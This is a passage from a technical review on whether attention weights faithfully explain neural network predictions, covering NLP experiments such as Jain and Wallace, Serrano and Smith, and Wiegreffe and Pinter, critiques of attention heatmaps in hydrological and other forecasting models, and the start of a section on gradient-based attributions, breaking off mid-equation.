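The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they put all their weight on different words. Weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) have a divergence of about 0.10. The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum, sometimes even for texts in which one word originally had most of the weight.

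Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody could say the model made its prediction because it attended to certain words, but they acknowledged that the attention layer itself might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### Setting weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the average vector would have shrunk towards zero and given the final layer an input unlike any in training. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and predicted reviewers' ratings of films, products and businesses.

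The next table shows how often removing the highest weight or a random one changed the predicted class. These models first combined words into sentences, and the weights are on the sentences.

| Dataset | Highest weight removed | Random weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the highest attention weight had more effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights show what the models use. But removing it left the decision unchanged in at least 85 percent of texts, even though these models typically divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy may partly explain this, since a question about sport can contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

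To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed weights in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. The fewer removals this took, the better the ranking. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and ranking by the product of the weight and its gradient. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than the random order. But in every model that mixed in context before the attention layer, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it took more. Ranking by the product often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

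The test somewhat favours the score that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, because that product is a linear estimate of the effect of setting the weight to zero, which is what the test does. The result still counts against attention weights as explanations, because someone reading a heatmap would expect the highest weights to mark what the decision depended on.

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted words from the input to models with five kinds of encoder, including BERT. Deleting the most attended word changed an average of 8.4 percent of decisions with one form of attention and 5.4 percent with another. Deleting the word with the highest product of attention weight and gradient instead raised these figures to 11.7 and 8.2 percent.

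They then trained models that multiply each attention weight by another score, which depends on the word but not its context. With the second form of attention, this raised the figure for weight times gradient from 8.2 percent to between 11.3 and 12.6 percent and lowered the figure for attention alone from 5.4 percent to between 4.3 and 4.8 percent. The attention weight is only one of two factors that scale each vector in these models, so it is not surprising that it became less informative on its own.

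### Retraining models with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but rejected the ones that replaced the weights. An attention layer and the rest of a model adapt to each other as they train together. In their view, Jain and Wallace had shown that other weights could give the same output, but not that any trained model would produce them. The search for those weights was also loosely constrained, because it started afresh for each text and could adjust a separate weight for every word while preserving only one number, the predicted probability. An average film review has 179 words.

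Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using six of Jain and Wallace's classification tasks. The simplest was to train the model with all its attention weights fixed at the same value. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDb film reviews. For AG News it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and for the hockey and baseball posts from 0.942 to 0.934. They set these last two tasks aside, arguing that attention cannot explain a model that does not need it. The hockey and baseball posts had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

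They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. On SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the weights stayed similar. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. Simply retraining the model can therefore change the heatmap for such a record.

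For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, and imposed a fixed set of weights on it during training and testing. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| None (it learned its own) | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
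| Weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's attention weights worked better than the weights the simple network learned itself, and Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary.

The last row comes from the fourth test, in which they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. If $b$ is the original model and $a$ the new one, training minimises

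$$
\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)
$$

TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no prediction is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. Training produces a complete model whose own attention layer computes the weights for every text, so the objection to the earlier search doesn't apply.

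On IMDb, one such model's attention weights were 0.615 away from the original model's, close to the maximum distance of 0.69. Its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its predicted probabilities differed by 0.022 on average. On SST, the weights could move almost as far as possible with little loss of performance, but on Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a distance of 0.646. For the same distance between weights, the trained models' predictions changed more than those in Jain and Wallace's search, so Wiegreffe and Pinter consider the earlier result exaggerated. They still confirmed that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews work reporting that training can even make attention maps misleading, by giving little weight to inputs that the model still uses.

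When Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the new weights on the simple network, it performed far worse than with the ordinary weights, except on the anemia data, where the new weights had stayed closer to the originals. They infer that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the link between words and predictions. But they also say that this test measures a kind of importance that is independent of the model, whereas an explanation is faithful only to a particular model. A word may be informative about film reviews in general even if a given LSTM obtained the same information from a neighbouring vector. The odd-looking weights may also accurately record how the retrained LSTM combines its vectors, if it has moved the relevant content into the vectors that those weights favour.

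### The disputed premises

Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that many sets of attention weights can give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace consider this a serious defect, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, not the only possible one. Whether the defect matters depends on what a heatmap is taken to show. If it is taken to show that the prediction needed the emphasis on "waste", a single different set of weights that gives the same prediction refutes that claim. If it is taken only as a record of how the model combined its vectors in this case, the other weights are irrelevant, but the heatmap then doesn't show what would have changed the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that an explanation must be unique when the aim is to understand how inputs lead to outputs,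 but not when it need only be plausible.

Researchers agree less on whether attention weights can be altered separately from the model that computed them. Bibal and colleagues cite Ju and colleagues (2021), who argue that a model with altered weights no longer counts as a trained model, so the manipulation is meaningless. That argument goes too far, because changing one part of a mechanism while holding the rest fixed is a normal way to test whether the part matters. The real problem is that the altered state may be unlike anything that occurred in training, in which case the model's response may be arbitrary.

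*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for a stated set of interventions, whose effects the scores must predict within a stated tolerance. Training must also have covered the altered states or explicitly regularised the model for them. Shuffling the attention weights in an ordinary LSTM fails this training condition, and deleting words often does too, so a strict reading would leave few valid tests for models not designed to be interpretable.

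Grimsley and colleagues (2020), whom Bibal and colleagues also discuss, argue that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between attention and the output from the model's other components. The objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment rests on the same difficulty, so it also applies to reading an ordinary heatmap as a causal explanation.

Naim and Asher argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken, and that their modified weights give minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for a model's output in tasks that require context. Their argument defends the part of attention that affects the output, not the raw heatmap. Both sides of the 2019 dispute rely mainly on experiments, and Lopardo and colleagues find no definitive theoretical support for either.

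Using gradients as the standard is also questionable, although Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted it. Jain and Wallace did not regard gradients or word removal as ground truth. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods and found only slight agreement among them. A low correlation with gradients therefore does not by itself show that attention is at fault. This problem affects Serrano and Smith's experiments less, because they judged every ranking by its effect on the model's decisions.

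### Whether attended inputs support the prediction

Like rollout scores, attention weights do not show whether an input supports or opposes the prediction. Jain and Wallace did not test this, since they compared attention with the size of each gradient and each change in output, not with its direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, did. They took the input $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring its sign, removed it, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$ fell:

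$$
\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}
$$

They counted a violation whenever the score and $\Delta C$ had opposite signs. For raw attention, this means that removing the most attended input made the model more confident. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank. The models included LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer, as well as VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images. The table shows the share of violations on three datasets.

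| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention to its lack of negative values. The table supports only part of that explanation, because multiplying by the size of the gradient helped at least as much as multiplying by its sign, even though the resulting scores are still never negative. Raw attention probably also picks out many inputs that have little effect either way. Removing one of these may raise or lower confidence by chance, and the test counts any rise as a violation, however small.

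Other measures of faithfulness did not detect these violations. In LXMERT, raw attention had violations in about 40 percent of cases, yet it did about as well as weight times gradient, or better, on a test of whether the highest-scoring inputs alone preserve the prediction. That test measures the combined effect of many inputs, so it can miss a single top-ranked input that opposes the prediction. Violations became more frequent as Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers. Weight times gradient also did worse on the transformers than on the simpler models, so results from a one-layer model may overstate how faithful an explanation would be in a deeper one.

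### Tests on large language models

Researchers can increase a text-generating model's attention to chosen tokens and see whether its predictions improve. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens. They chose these tokens because inserting commas at clause boundaries had made predictions 40 to 80 tokens later deteriorate less, which suggested that function tokens help a model retain context.

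Dangal and Shakya added a bonus of up to 2 to the score of every function token before softmax, in all heads and layers. At the largest bonus, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA 3.2 models did no better, and the larger LLaMA model seemed to do worse. In the fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through what their internal vectors contain, not through the attention they receive.

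The experiment does not fully establish this. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention rose at a distance of 5 tokens, but did not confirm this at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they looked for better predictions. They also used only two random seeds for each LLaMA model. Pushing every head in the same direction may also have disrupted some heads while helping others.

Attention fell faster with distance in some models than in others. In GPT-2, attention to a token 80 positions back was 92 percent lower than to one 5 positions back, and in OPT-1.3B it was 82 percent lower. These differences did not predict how well a model could retrieve a fact from earlier in the text. But the figures are averages over all heads and layers, so a single head specialised in retrieving facts would barely affect them.

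*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between weights and effects in a network whose layers take a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs, so the weights apply to layers instead of words. In the feed-forward parts of the network, the current block's output had the largest average weight, 0.603, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The original word vectors had less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38. Removing another source, with an average weight of nearly 0.1, had no detectable effect.

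Some recent work no longer relies on attention weights alone to measure importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores each token by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector and by the measured effect of the whole head on the prediction. A head that does not affect the prediction therefore contributes nothing to the score, whatever its attention weights. The intervention used to measure this effect changes the head's entire output at once, so the division of credit among tokens within a head is still an assumption.

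*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network to turn attention in BERT's last layer into importance scores. For each word, the network receives 24 attention weights, one from and one to the summary token in each of 12 heads. It was trained on words that people or another language model had marked as justifying the correct label. On a test of grammatical acceptability, its selections matched human ones with an F1 of 0.468, compared with 0.356 for the best of 13 other methods. Mihaila prefers comparison with human judgements to tests that delete words, because deletion creates unnatural inputs. However, agreement with people shows only that the scores are plausible, and not that they are faithful to what BERT used.

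### When attention tracked importance

Attention was most informative when the model mixed little information between words before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith trained some models without an encoder, so attention applied directly to the word vectors. Far fewer removals were then needed to change the decision, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Among the models that attended directly to words, those with convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its close neighbours, fell between those with no encoder and those with recurrent encoders. A river model with attention on top of an LSTM is at the end of this range where attention was least informative.

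Attention weights also mattered more when a few words were decisive. When Jain and Wallace's model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and their search found no very different weights that preserved it. They suggest this is because a few words indicate diabetes very reliably. A prediction that a patient doesn't have diabetes need not depend on any particular part of the text, and for records without diabetes the search easily found very different weights that preserved the prediction.

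How much attention weights explain also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which altering the learned weights made performance much worse on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks require the model to relate two sequences. When a model only had to classify a single text, its attention layer worked more like a gate that scales each vector, and the weights explained little.

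Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention weights and gradients do not show the same pattern. The means were 0.36 to 0.42 for sentence pairs, about the same as for film reviews, and only 0.20 for questions about news stories. Yet Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights rarely left the output unchanged for the news questions, where the answer is one of many possible names instead of a yes or no. Attention can evidently affect the output without ranking words as gradients do.

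In transformers, separate heads can be more informative than their average. Bibal and colleagues cite studies in which individual heads of BERT and GPT-2 followed grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its direct object. These studies describe what a head generally does, but do not show that a particular prediction used the relation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to combine the attention weights of different heads to estimate how removing parts of the input would affect a particular prediction. Its scores were about as good as those of methods that need much more computation.

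## Attention maps in environmental forecasting

The 2019 experiments used models that process text, where any reader can judge whether "waste" is a sensible word to highlight in a film review. Environmental researchers look at attention weights on days, weather variables and places, and usually judge them by whether they agree with what the researchers know about rivers. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible. A few recent studies have instead compared the weights with the model's behaviour, but most are from outside hydrology.

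### Weights on weather forecasts in Florida and Louisiana

*Interpretable Transformer Neural Network Prediction of Diverse Environmental Time Series* (2024) tested transformers on streamflow, stage (the height of the water surface), water temperature and salinity in the Peace River watershed in Florida and the northern Gulf of Mexico in Louisiana. The models received past observations and weather forecasts for many locations, and predicted one to fourteen days ahead. The study measured accuracy with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency,

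$$
\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}
$$

where $y_t$ is the observed value, $\hat y_t$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the observed mean. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. These transformers scored between 0.78 and 0.99.

A sensitivity analysis usually means changing an input and measuring how much the output changes. This study's sensitivity analysis used the trained models' attention weights to estimate the relative influence of each input variable on each predicted quantity at each forecast range. It found that the models used the weather forecasts more as the range grew, and concluded that they had learned the physical patterns behind the data.

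The trend is what a hydrologist would hope for, since today's river level is a good guide to tomorrow's but a poor guide to the level in two weeks. But it could also arise because longer-range predictions use more days of forecast weather. Suppose a model's input has one position for each of 30 past days and one for each day of forecast weather. If the model had learned nothing about when forecasts are useful and weighted every position equally, the forecasts' share of attention would still rise from 3 percent (1/31) at a range of one day to 32 percent (14/44) at fourteen days.

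The study's abstract cites physical patterns to support its interpretation, but does not report a test of whether altering an attended input changes the prediction. One such test would replace the weather forecasts with seasonal averages and compare how much the predicted flow changes one day ahead and fourteen days ahead.

### Weights over variables and weights over days

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model from Google, produces two sets of weights that are easy to confuse. On each day $t$ it first turns every input variable $j$ into a vector $\xi_{t,j}$ and combines these vectors using *variable-selection weights* $v_{t,j}$:

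$$
z_t = \sum_j v_{t,j}\,\xi_{t,j}, \qquad \sum_j v_{t,j} = 1
$$

An LSTM then reads the combined vectors $z_t$ in order and produces a vector $u_s$ for each day $s$. Only after that does an attention layer average over days:

$$
\sum_s a_{t,s}\,W u_s, \qquad \sum_s a_{t,s} = 1
$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. So $v$ divides one day's weight among precipitation, temperature and the other variables, while $a$ divides weight among days. All the attention heads share the matrix $W$, so averaging their weights loses nothing here, unlike in an ordinary transformer.

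Multiplying a day's attention weight by a variable's selection weight does not give a valid score for that variable on that day. For example, 3 May might have an attention weight of 0.2, and precipitation a variable-selection weight of 0.6 on that day. The rain of 3 May can't be given a score of 0.12, because the LSTM between the two steps produces a vector for 3 May that also reflects earlier days. The LSTM's output also bypasses the attention layer through another path.

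Variable-selection weights have a clearer meaning, since the model applies them before it combines information from different days. However, they multiply vectors of different lengths, and the model computes each weight from all of the day's variables, so a variable with a small weight can still affect the forecast by changing the other variables' weights. If two correlated inputs, such as the daily minimum and maximum temperatures, carry almost the same information, training can put the weight on either.

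Sadeghi Tabas, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Physics-Guided Deep Neural Networks With Recurrence and Attention Mechanisms*, trained this design on daily flow in 531 US catchments. The weather inputs were precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure. The model also received fixed attributes of each catchment, such as its soil and topography. "Physics-guided" refers to these attributes, not to any physical law built into the model. Sadeghi Tabas and colleagues interpret the model using its two built-in sets of weights, which they regard as identifying the most relevant variables and times.

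They did change some of the model's inputs by adding increasing amounts of random noise to individual catchment attributes. That can show how much the predictions depend on soil or slope, but it does not test the weights on days or weather variables.

Sadeghi Tabas and colleagues also argue that transformers suit rainfall-runoff modelling because causal attention respects the direction from cause to effect. A causal mask only prevents the model from using later time steps at each position, and an ordinary forward LSTM cannot use them either. An attention head can still put weight on an earlier quantity that merely accompanies the cause.

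Other work also presents readable attention weights without testing whether the model relies on them. *Interpretable water level forecaster with spatiotemporal causal attention mechanisms*, a study of the Han River in Seoul, presents numerical measures of interpretability and recommends them because they agree with common knowledge. By that standard, if a model predicted well for a physically wrong reason, it would look less interpretable the more faithfully its weights showed that reason.

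### Glaciers and upstream pixels

*AI-Driven Reinvention of Hydrological Modeling for Accurate Predictions and Interpretation* (Xia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduces HydroTrace, a model that predicts river flow on the Tibetan Plateau. One of its attention mechanisms weights regions at each time step, and another weights the features within each grid cell. After training on 2015 and 2016, the model had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.98 for those years at both sites, but only 0.68 and 0.73 for 2017. To interpret the model, Xia and colleagues retrained it on all three years at one site, Yangcun. The NSE was again 0.98, but this left no unseen year for testing whether the patterns it had learned held.

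They then averaged the attention weights by month. The weight on monthly glacial runoff was about 0.085 in December and 0.077 in March, and fell to 0.024 in July, when the weight on daily precipitation peaked at 0.120. They concluded that glacial meltwater sustains the river in winter and that monsoon rain matters more than meltwater in summer.

The numbers fit that account poorly. Softmax weights sum to one, so a rise in one weight lowers the others, but only in proportion to their size. If the rise in precipitation's weight to 0.120 had been the only change, the other weights would have kept at least 88 percent of their size, and glacial runoff's weight would have fallen from 0.077 to no less than 0.068. Most of its fall to 0.024 must have another cause. Glaciers on the plateau also melt mainly in the warm months, so a December peak in the weight is unlikely to reflect a December peak in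 meltwater.

Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. Xia and colleagues take the weight on snowmelt in April (0.0024) to mean that meltwater adds to the flow, and the much larger weight on surface reflectivity in October (0.0139) to mean that fresh snow slows melting. Both interpretations are sound hydrology, but the direction of each effect comes from the interpreter's knowledge of hydrology. Xia and colleagues describe their interpretations as consistent with observations, which is a judgement of plausibility. They could have measured the influence of glacial runoff on the predictions by altering that input in December and again in July.

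*HydroGAT* (Sarkar, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a flood model and maps its attention weights. The model divides two river basins in the US Midwest into pixels of 4 km² and predicts hourly flow at the gauges. A transformer processes each pixel's recent history, and a second network passes information between pixels in the direction of water flow and along additional links between gauges. Sarkar and colleagues present the weights as showing which upstream pixels and past hours drive each prediction, and describe the resulting maps as sparse and structured.

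Some of that structure comes from the model's design. Each pixel sends information only to its steepest downhill neighbour, so the weights on these links can only point upstream. Each hour can attend only to the previous 24 hours, because Sarkar and colleagues expect older rain to have drained away. They also added a bias that steers attention according to precipitation. A map that highlights wet hours and upstream land would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned from the data that either matters.

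HydroGAT can also use rain from before the 24-hour limit, because after the transformer it updates a hidden state hour by hour over the whole input window. With a 72-hour window, rain from 60 hours ago could still alter the forecast, although the last hour's attention weights would not cover it. Sarkar and colleagues also removed components to see what each contributed. That kind of test can show that an attention layer improves accuracy, but not whether the layer's weights rank pixels correctly. Testing the ranking would require changing the rain at a heavily weighted pixel and at a lightly weighted one equally far upstream, then comparing the predicted floods.

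### The most attended hour and the peak in demand

In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) tested whether the hour with the highest attention weight explains when a model expects electricity demand to peak. The model predicts Panama's demand for each hour of the next day. It condenses the past 168 hours of demand into a summary vector, which then assigns attention weights to 24 positions, one for each coming hour. These positions hold temperature, humidity, cloud water and wind at three places, along with calendar information. The weather data came from historical records, so the model received the actual weather for the day it was predicting rather than a forecast.

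In this model, the most attended hour was a poor guide to the real peak. Over 31 days in January 2019, it missed the peak by a median of 5 hours and never matched it. The model's predicted peak missed by a median of 0 hours, matched exactly on 52 percent of days, and was closer than the most attended hour on 27 days.

The position of the maximum can be unstable when weights are nearly equal, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also summed the weights within one hour of the peak. Equal weights would put 3/24, or 12.5 percent, of the total in that interval. The model put about 14.5 percent there, and about as much around the hour when demand had peaked a week earlier.

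The weights were far from random, though. Daily profiles had an average correlation of 0.83 with the mean profile. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather with its training average, the profile became almost flat, which they take as evidence that it depends on the weather and not just on the position of each hour. The result is convincing on that narrow point. With identical weather at every hour, the 24 positions differ only in calendar information and any signal of their order, so the weights had to be nearly equal unless the model relied on those. But the experiment measured how the weights respond to the inputs, not how the forecast responds to the weights, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka call it a sensitivity probe and not a causal intervention.

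Retraining changed the size of the mismatch. On the 30 days common to all three training runs, the most attended hour was off by a median of 4.5, 6 and 1 hours, while the forecast's median error was 0 in each run. A researcher who had trained only the third model might have found its heatmap persuasive.

The model's design makes the mismatch less surprising. The summary vector attends once, and the result helps produce all 24 predicted values, so no attention weight is specific to one hour's prediction. Repeating the peak hour from a week earlier did as well as the model on both measures of timing. The model may therefore have taken the timing of the peak mostly from past demand, which reaches the output without passing through these weights, and used the weather to adjust the level.

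### Masking the most attended variables

In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) altered the attention weights directly. Their model, CVTA (cross-variable temporal attention), predicts the next value of irregularly measured variables. It keeps each variable's latest value, recent slope and time since last measurement, and places its attention weights on variables instead of on times. They evaluated its accuracy on climate and hospital data, but report the test of its weights only for Physionet, a set of intensive-care records with 37 variables.

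Joshi and Hauskrecht tested attention weights with Serrano and Smith's method, which sets chosen weights to zero and rescales the rest. Zeroing the three largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, from an original value of about 0.002. Zeroing the three smallest changed it by −0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

Part of the contrast follows from arithmetic. Setting a near-zero weight to zero barely changes the weighted average, whatever the variable, while removing a large one can change it drastically. In one example, a patient with high creatinine (a marker of poor kidney function), the three largest weights made up 91 percent of the total. Masking them would multiply all the others by eleven, giving a mixture that may never have occurred in training. For blood oxygen saturation, masking the top three weights raised the error to about 130 times its original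 value, compared with 1.4 times for the liver enzyme ALT. Some of these increases may reflect the unfamiliar mixture more than the loss of useful information.

Joshi and Hauskrecht did not mask three variables at random, which would have shown how much damage rescaling does when the variables are chosen arbitrarily. The model's structure does give a reason to trust its attention weights. Each variable's vector contains only that variable when attention is applied, so the weight on creatinine cannot reflect information from another variable.

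Even so, the weights apply to only a small part of some predictions, because the model adds the output of its attention layers to the last observed value. For the patient with high creatinine, the last measurement was 8.89 and the prediction was 9.34, so the attention layers added 0.45. The weight of 0.84 on creatinine itself describes only how the model arrived at that increase, since the model would have added the 8.89 whatever the weight was.

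### Masking the most attended weeks

In *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026) included random masking in a similar test. Their model predicts influenza-like illness in the United States 12 weeks ahead from 36 weeks of surveillance figures and written summaries. The figures attend to the text in one attention pathway, and the text attends to the figures in the other. For each pathway, they masked three weeks and recorded the rise in mean squared error.

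| Pathway, as labelled in the study | Three most attended weeks | Three random weeks | Three least attended weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to numerical | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Numerical to text | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

Hashemi and colleagues found the same order in both pathways, and it persisted when they masked anything from one to twelve weeks. In the text-to-numerical pathway, however, the most attended weeks were overwhelmingly the most recent. Recent weeks matter to almost any forecast, so masking them would probably have raised the error regardless of their attention weights. The researchers say this limits what the result can prove.

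It is also unclear whether the masking removed text or numerical data. In the study's equations, the text-to-numerical pathway has text attending to numerical data, so the masked weeks would hold numerical data, but the discussion attributes the large effect to the loss of text. If the masked weeks held recent case figures, a large effect would be expected.

If the three masked weeks held text, the effect of masking them is strangely large. In a comparison of single training runs, a version of the model trained without any text had an error of 1.085, against 1.032 for the full model. Training without text thus raised the error by about 0.05, while masking three weeks of text after training raised it by 1.44. The trained model may have come to depend on text that it could have learned to do without, or the masked input may have been so unfamiliar that the output became erratic.

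### Separating attention from recency

Hashemi and colleagues suggest a masking design that varies recency and attention independently. A simple version compares only weeks of the same age. For each forecast $i$, mask one week at a time and record the change in the forecast, $\Delta_{i,k}$, when the masked week is $k$ weeks old. Then fit

$$
\Delta_{i,k} = \alpha_k + \beta\, a_{i,k} + \varepsilon_{i,k}
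$$

where $a_{i,k}$ is the attention weight on that week, $\alpha_k$ is a separate constant for each age and $\varepsilon_{i,k}$ is the remaining error. The constants absorb the effect of recency. A positive $\beta$ means that, among weeks of equal age, those with more attention matter more.

Suppose that masking the latest week always changes the forecast by 10 cases, whether its weight is 0.2 or 0.6, and that masking a week from five months ago always changes it by 1, whether its weight is 0.01 or 0.05. Masking the most attended weeks would then change the forecast far more than masking random ones, and the weights would pass the test that Hashemi and colleagues ran. But $\beta$ would be zero, and always selecting the latest weeks, regardless of attention, would explain the model equally well. That rule is a useful comparison and requires only one more masking run.

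The regression works only if the weight on inputs of a given age varies between forecasts. If the attention profile hardly changes, as in the Panama model, the experimenter has to create variation, either by swapping the weights of a recent and an older week while leaving their vectors in place, or by giving every forecast the average profile. If the predictions barely change, the particular weights in each forecast explain very little.

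Snowy catchments would suit such a test better than influenza. The *NeuralHydrology* study found that in its snowy basin, old inputs matter a great deal in the melt season and hardly at all in late summer. If a river model's attention shifted to winter days during the melt, and masking those days changed the forecast, recency could not explain the agreement between attention and masking.

### Why the masking and peak-timing results are compatible

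The Panama study and the masking studies tested different claims about whether attention explains forecasts, so their apparently conflicting results can both hold in one model. Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether the location of the largest weight matches an event in the output. The two masking studies tested whether the forecast gets worse when heavily weighted inputs are removed. For example, the temperature at 6 a.m. may be a good guide to how hot the whole day will be. A demand model could then put most of its weight on 6 a.m. and lose accuracy when that hour is masked, while correctly predicting a peak at 2 p.m.

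The masking results are also weaker evidence about single forecasts than they seem. Serrano and Smith found a similar contrast in models where attention still ranked importance poorly, and the CVTA and influenza results are averages over many predictions.

Both studies measured the change in error, which depends on the observed outcome as well as on the model. If masking a variable moves a prediction from 2 units too high to 2 units too low, the squared error stays the same even though the prediction has moved by 4 units. To explain the model, it is better to measure the change in the prediction. For the Panama model, that would mean altering the weather one hour at a time and recording how far the predicted peak moves.

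## How gradient and Shapley attributions work and where they fail

A plain LSTM has no attention weights to read or mask, so researchers usually explain its predictions with *attributions*, scores for how much each input contributed to one prediction. Several formulas produce these scores, and they can give different results for the same model and input even when applied correctly.

### Six methods applied to one function

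Suppose a toy model predicts runoff as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is soil wetness and $x_2$ is rainfall, both on arbitrary scales. For a wetness of 2 and a rainfall of 3, it predicts a runoff of 6.

The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ alone changes slightly. Here the gradient is (3, 2), so adding 0.1 to wetness would raise the prediction by 0.3, and adding 0.1 to rainfall would raise it by 0.2. The gradient measures sensitivity and does not divide the prediction of 6 between the inputs. It also misses an input whose effect has levelled off, such as snow beyond a certain depth. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, whose gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if $x$ dropped to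 0.

*Input times gradient* is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model with no constant term, these products add up to the prediction. For the runoff model, the products are (6, 6). They add up to twice the output because each input gets credit for the whole interaction.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards from the output, like AttnLRP. If unit $j$ is a weighted sum of the values $a_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, the basic rule gives unit $i$ the relevance

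$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j
$$

The total again stays constant, but how it is split between the inputs can depend on how the network computes its function. One network might compute the product as $\tfrac14[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2]$ and another as $\exp(\ln x_1 + \ln x_2)$. Their outputs are identical for all positive inputs. If relevance passes unchanged through the squares, logarithms and exponential, the first network's scores are (3, 3) and the second's are about (2.3, 3.7).

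Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, because two models that always make the same predictions should receive the same explanation. This requirement is called implementation invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that meet it. The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know how the output responds to the inputs, but less obviously for someone who wants to know how the network arrives at the output.

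*Integrated gradients*, the method behind the European flood heatmaps, compares the input $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that the user chooses:

$$
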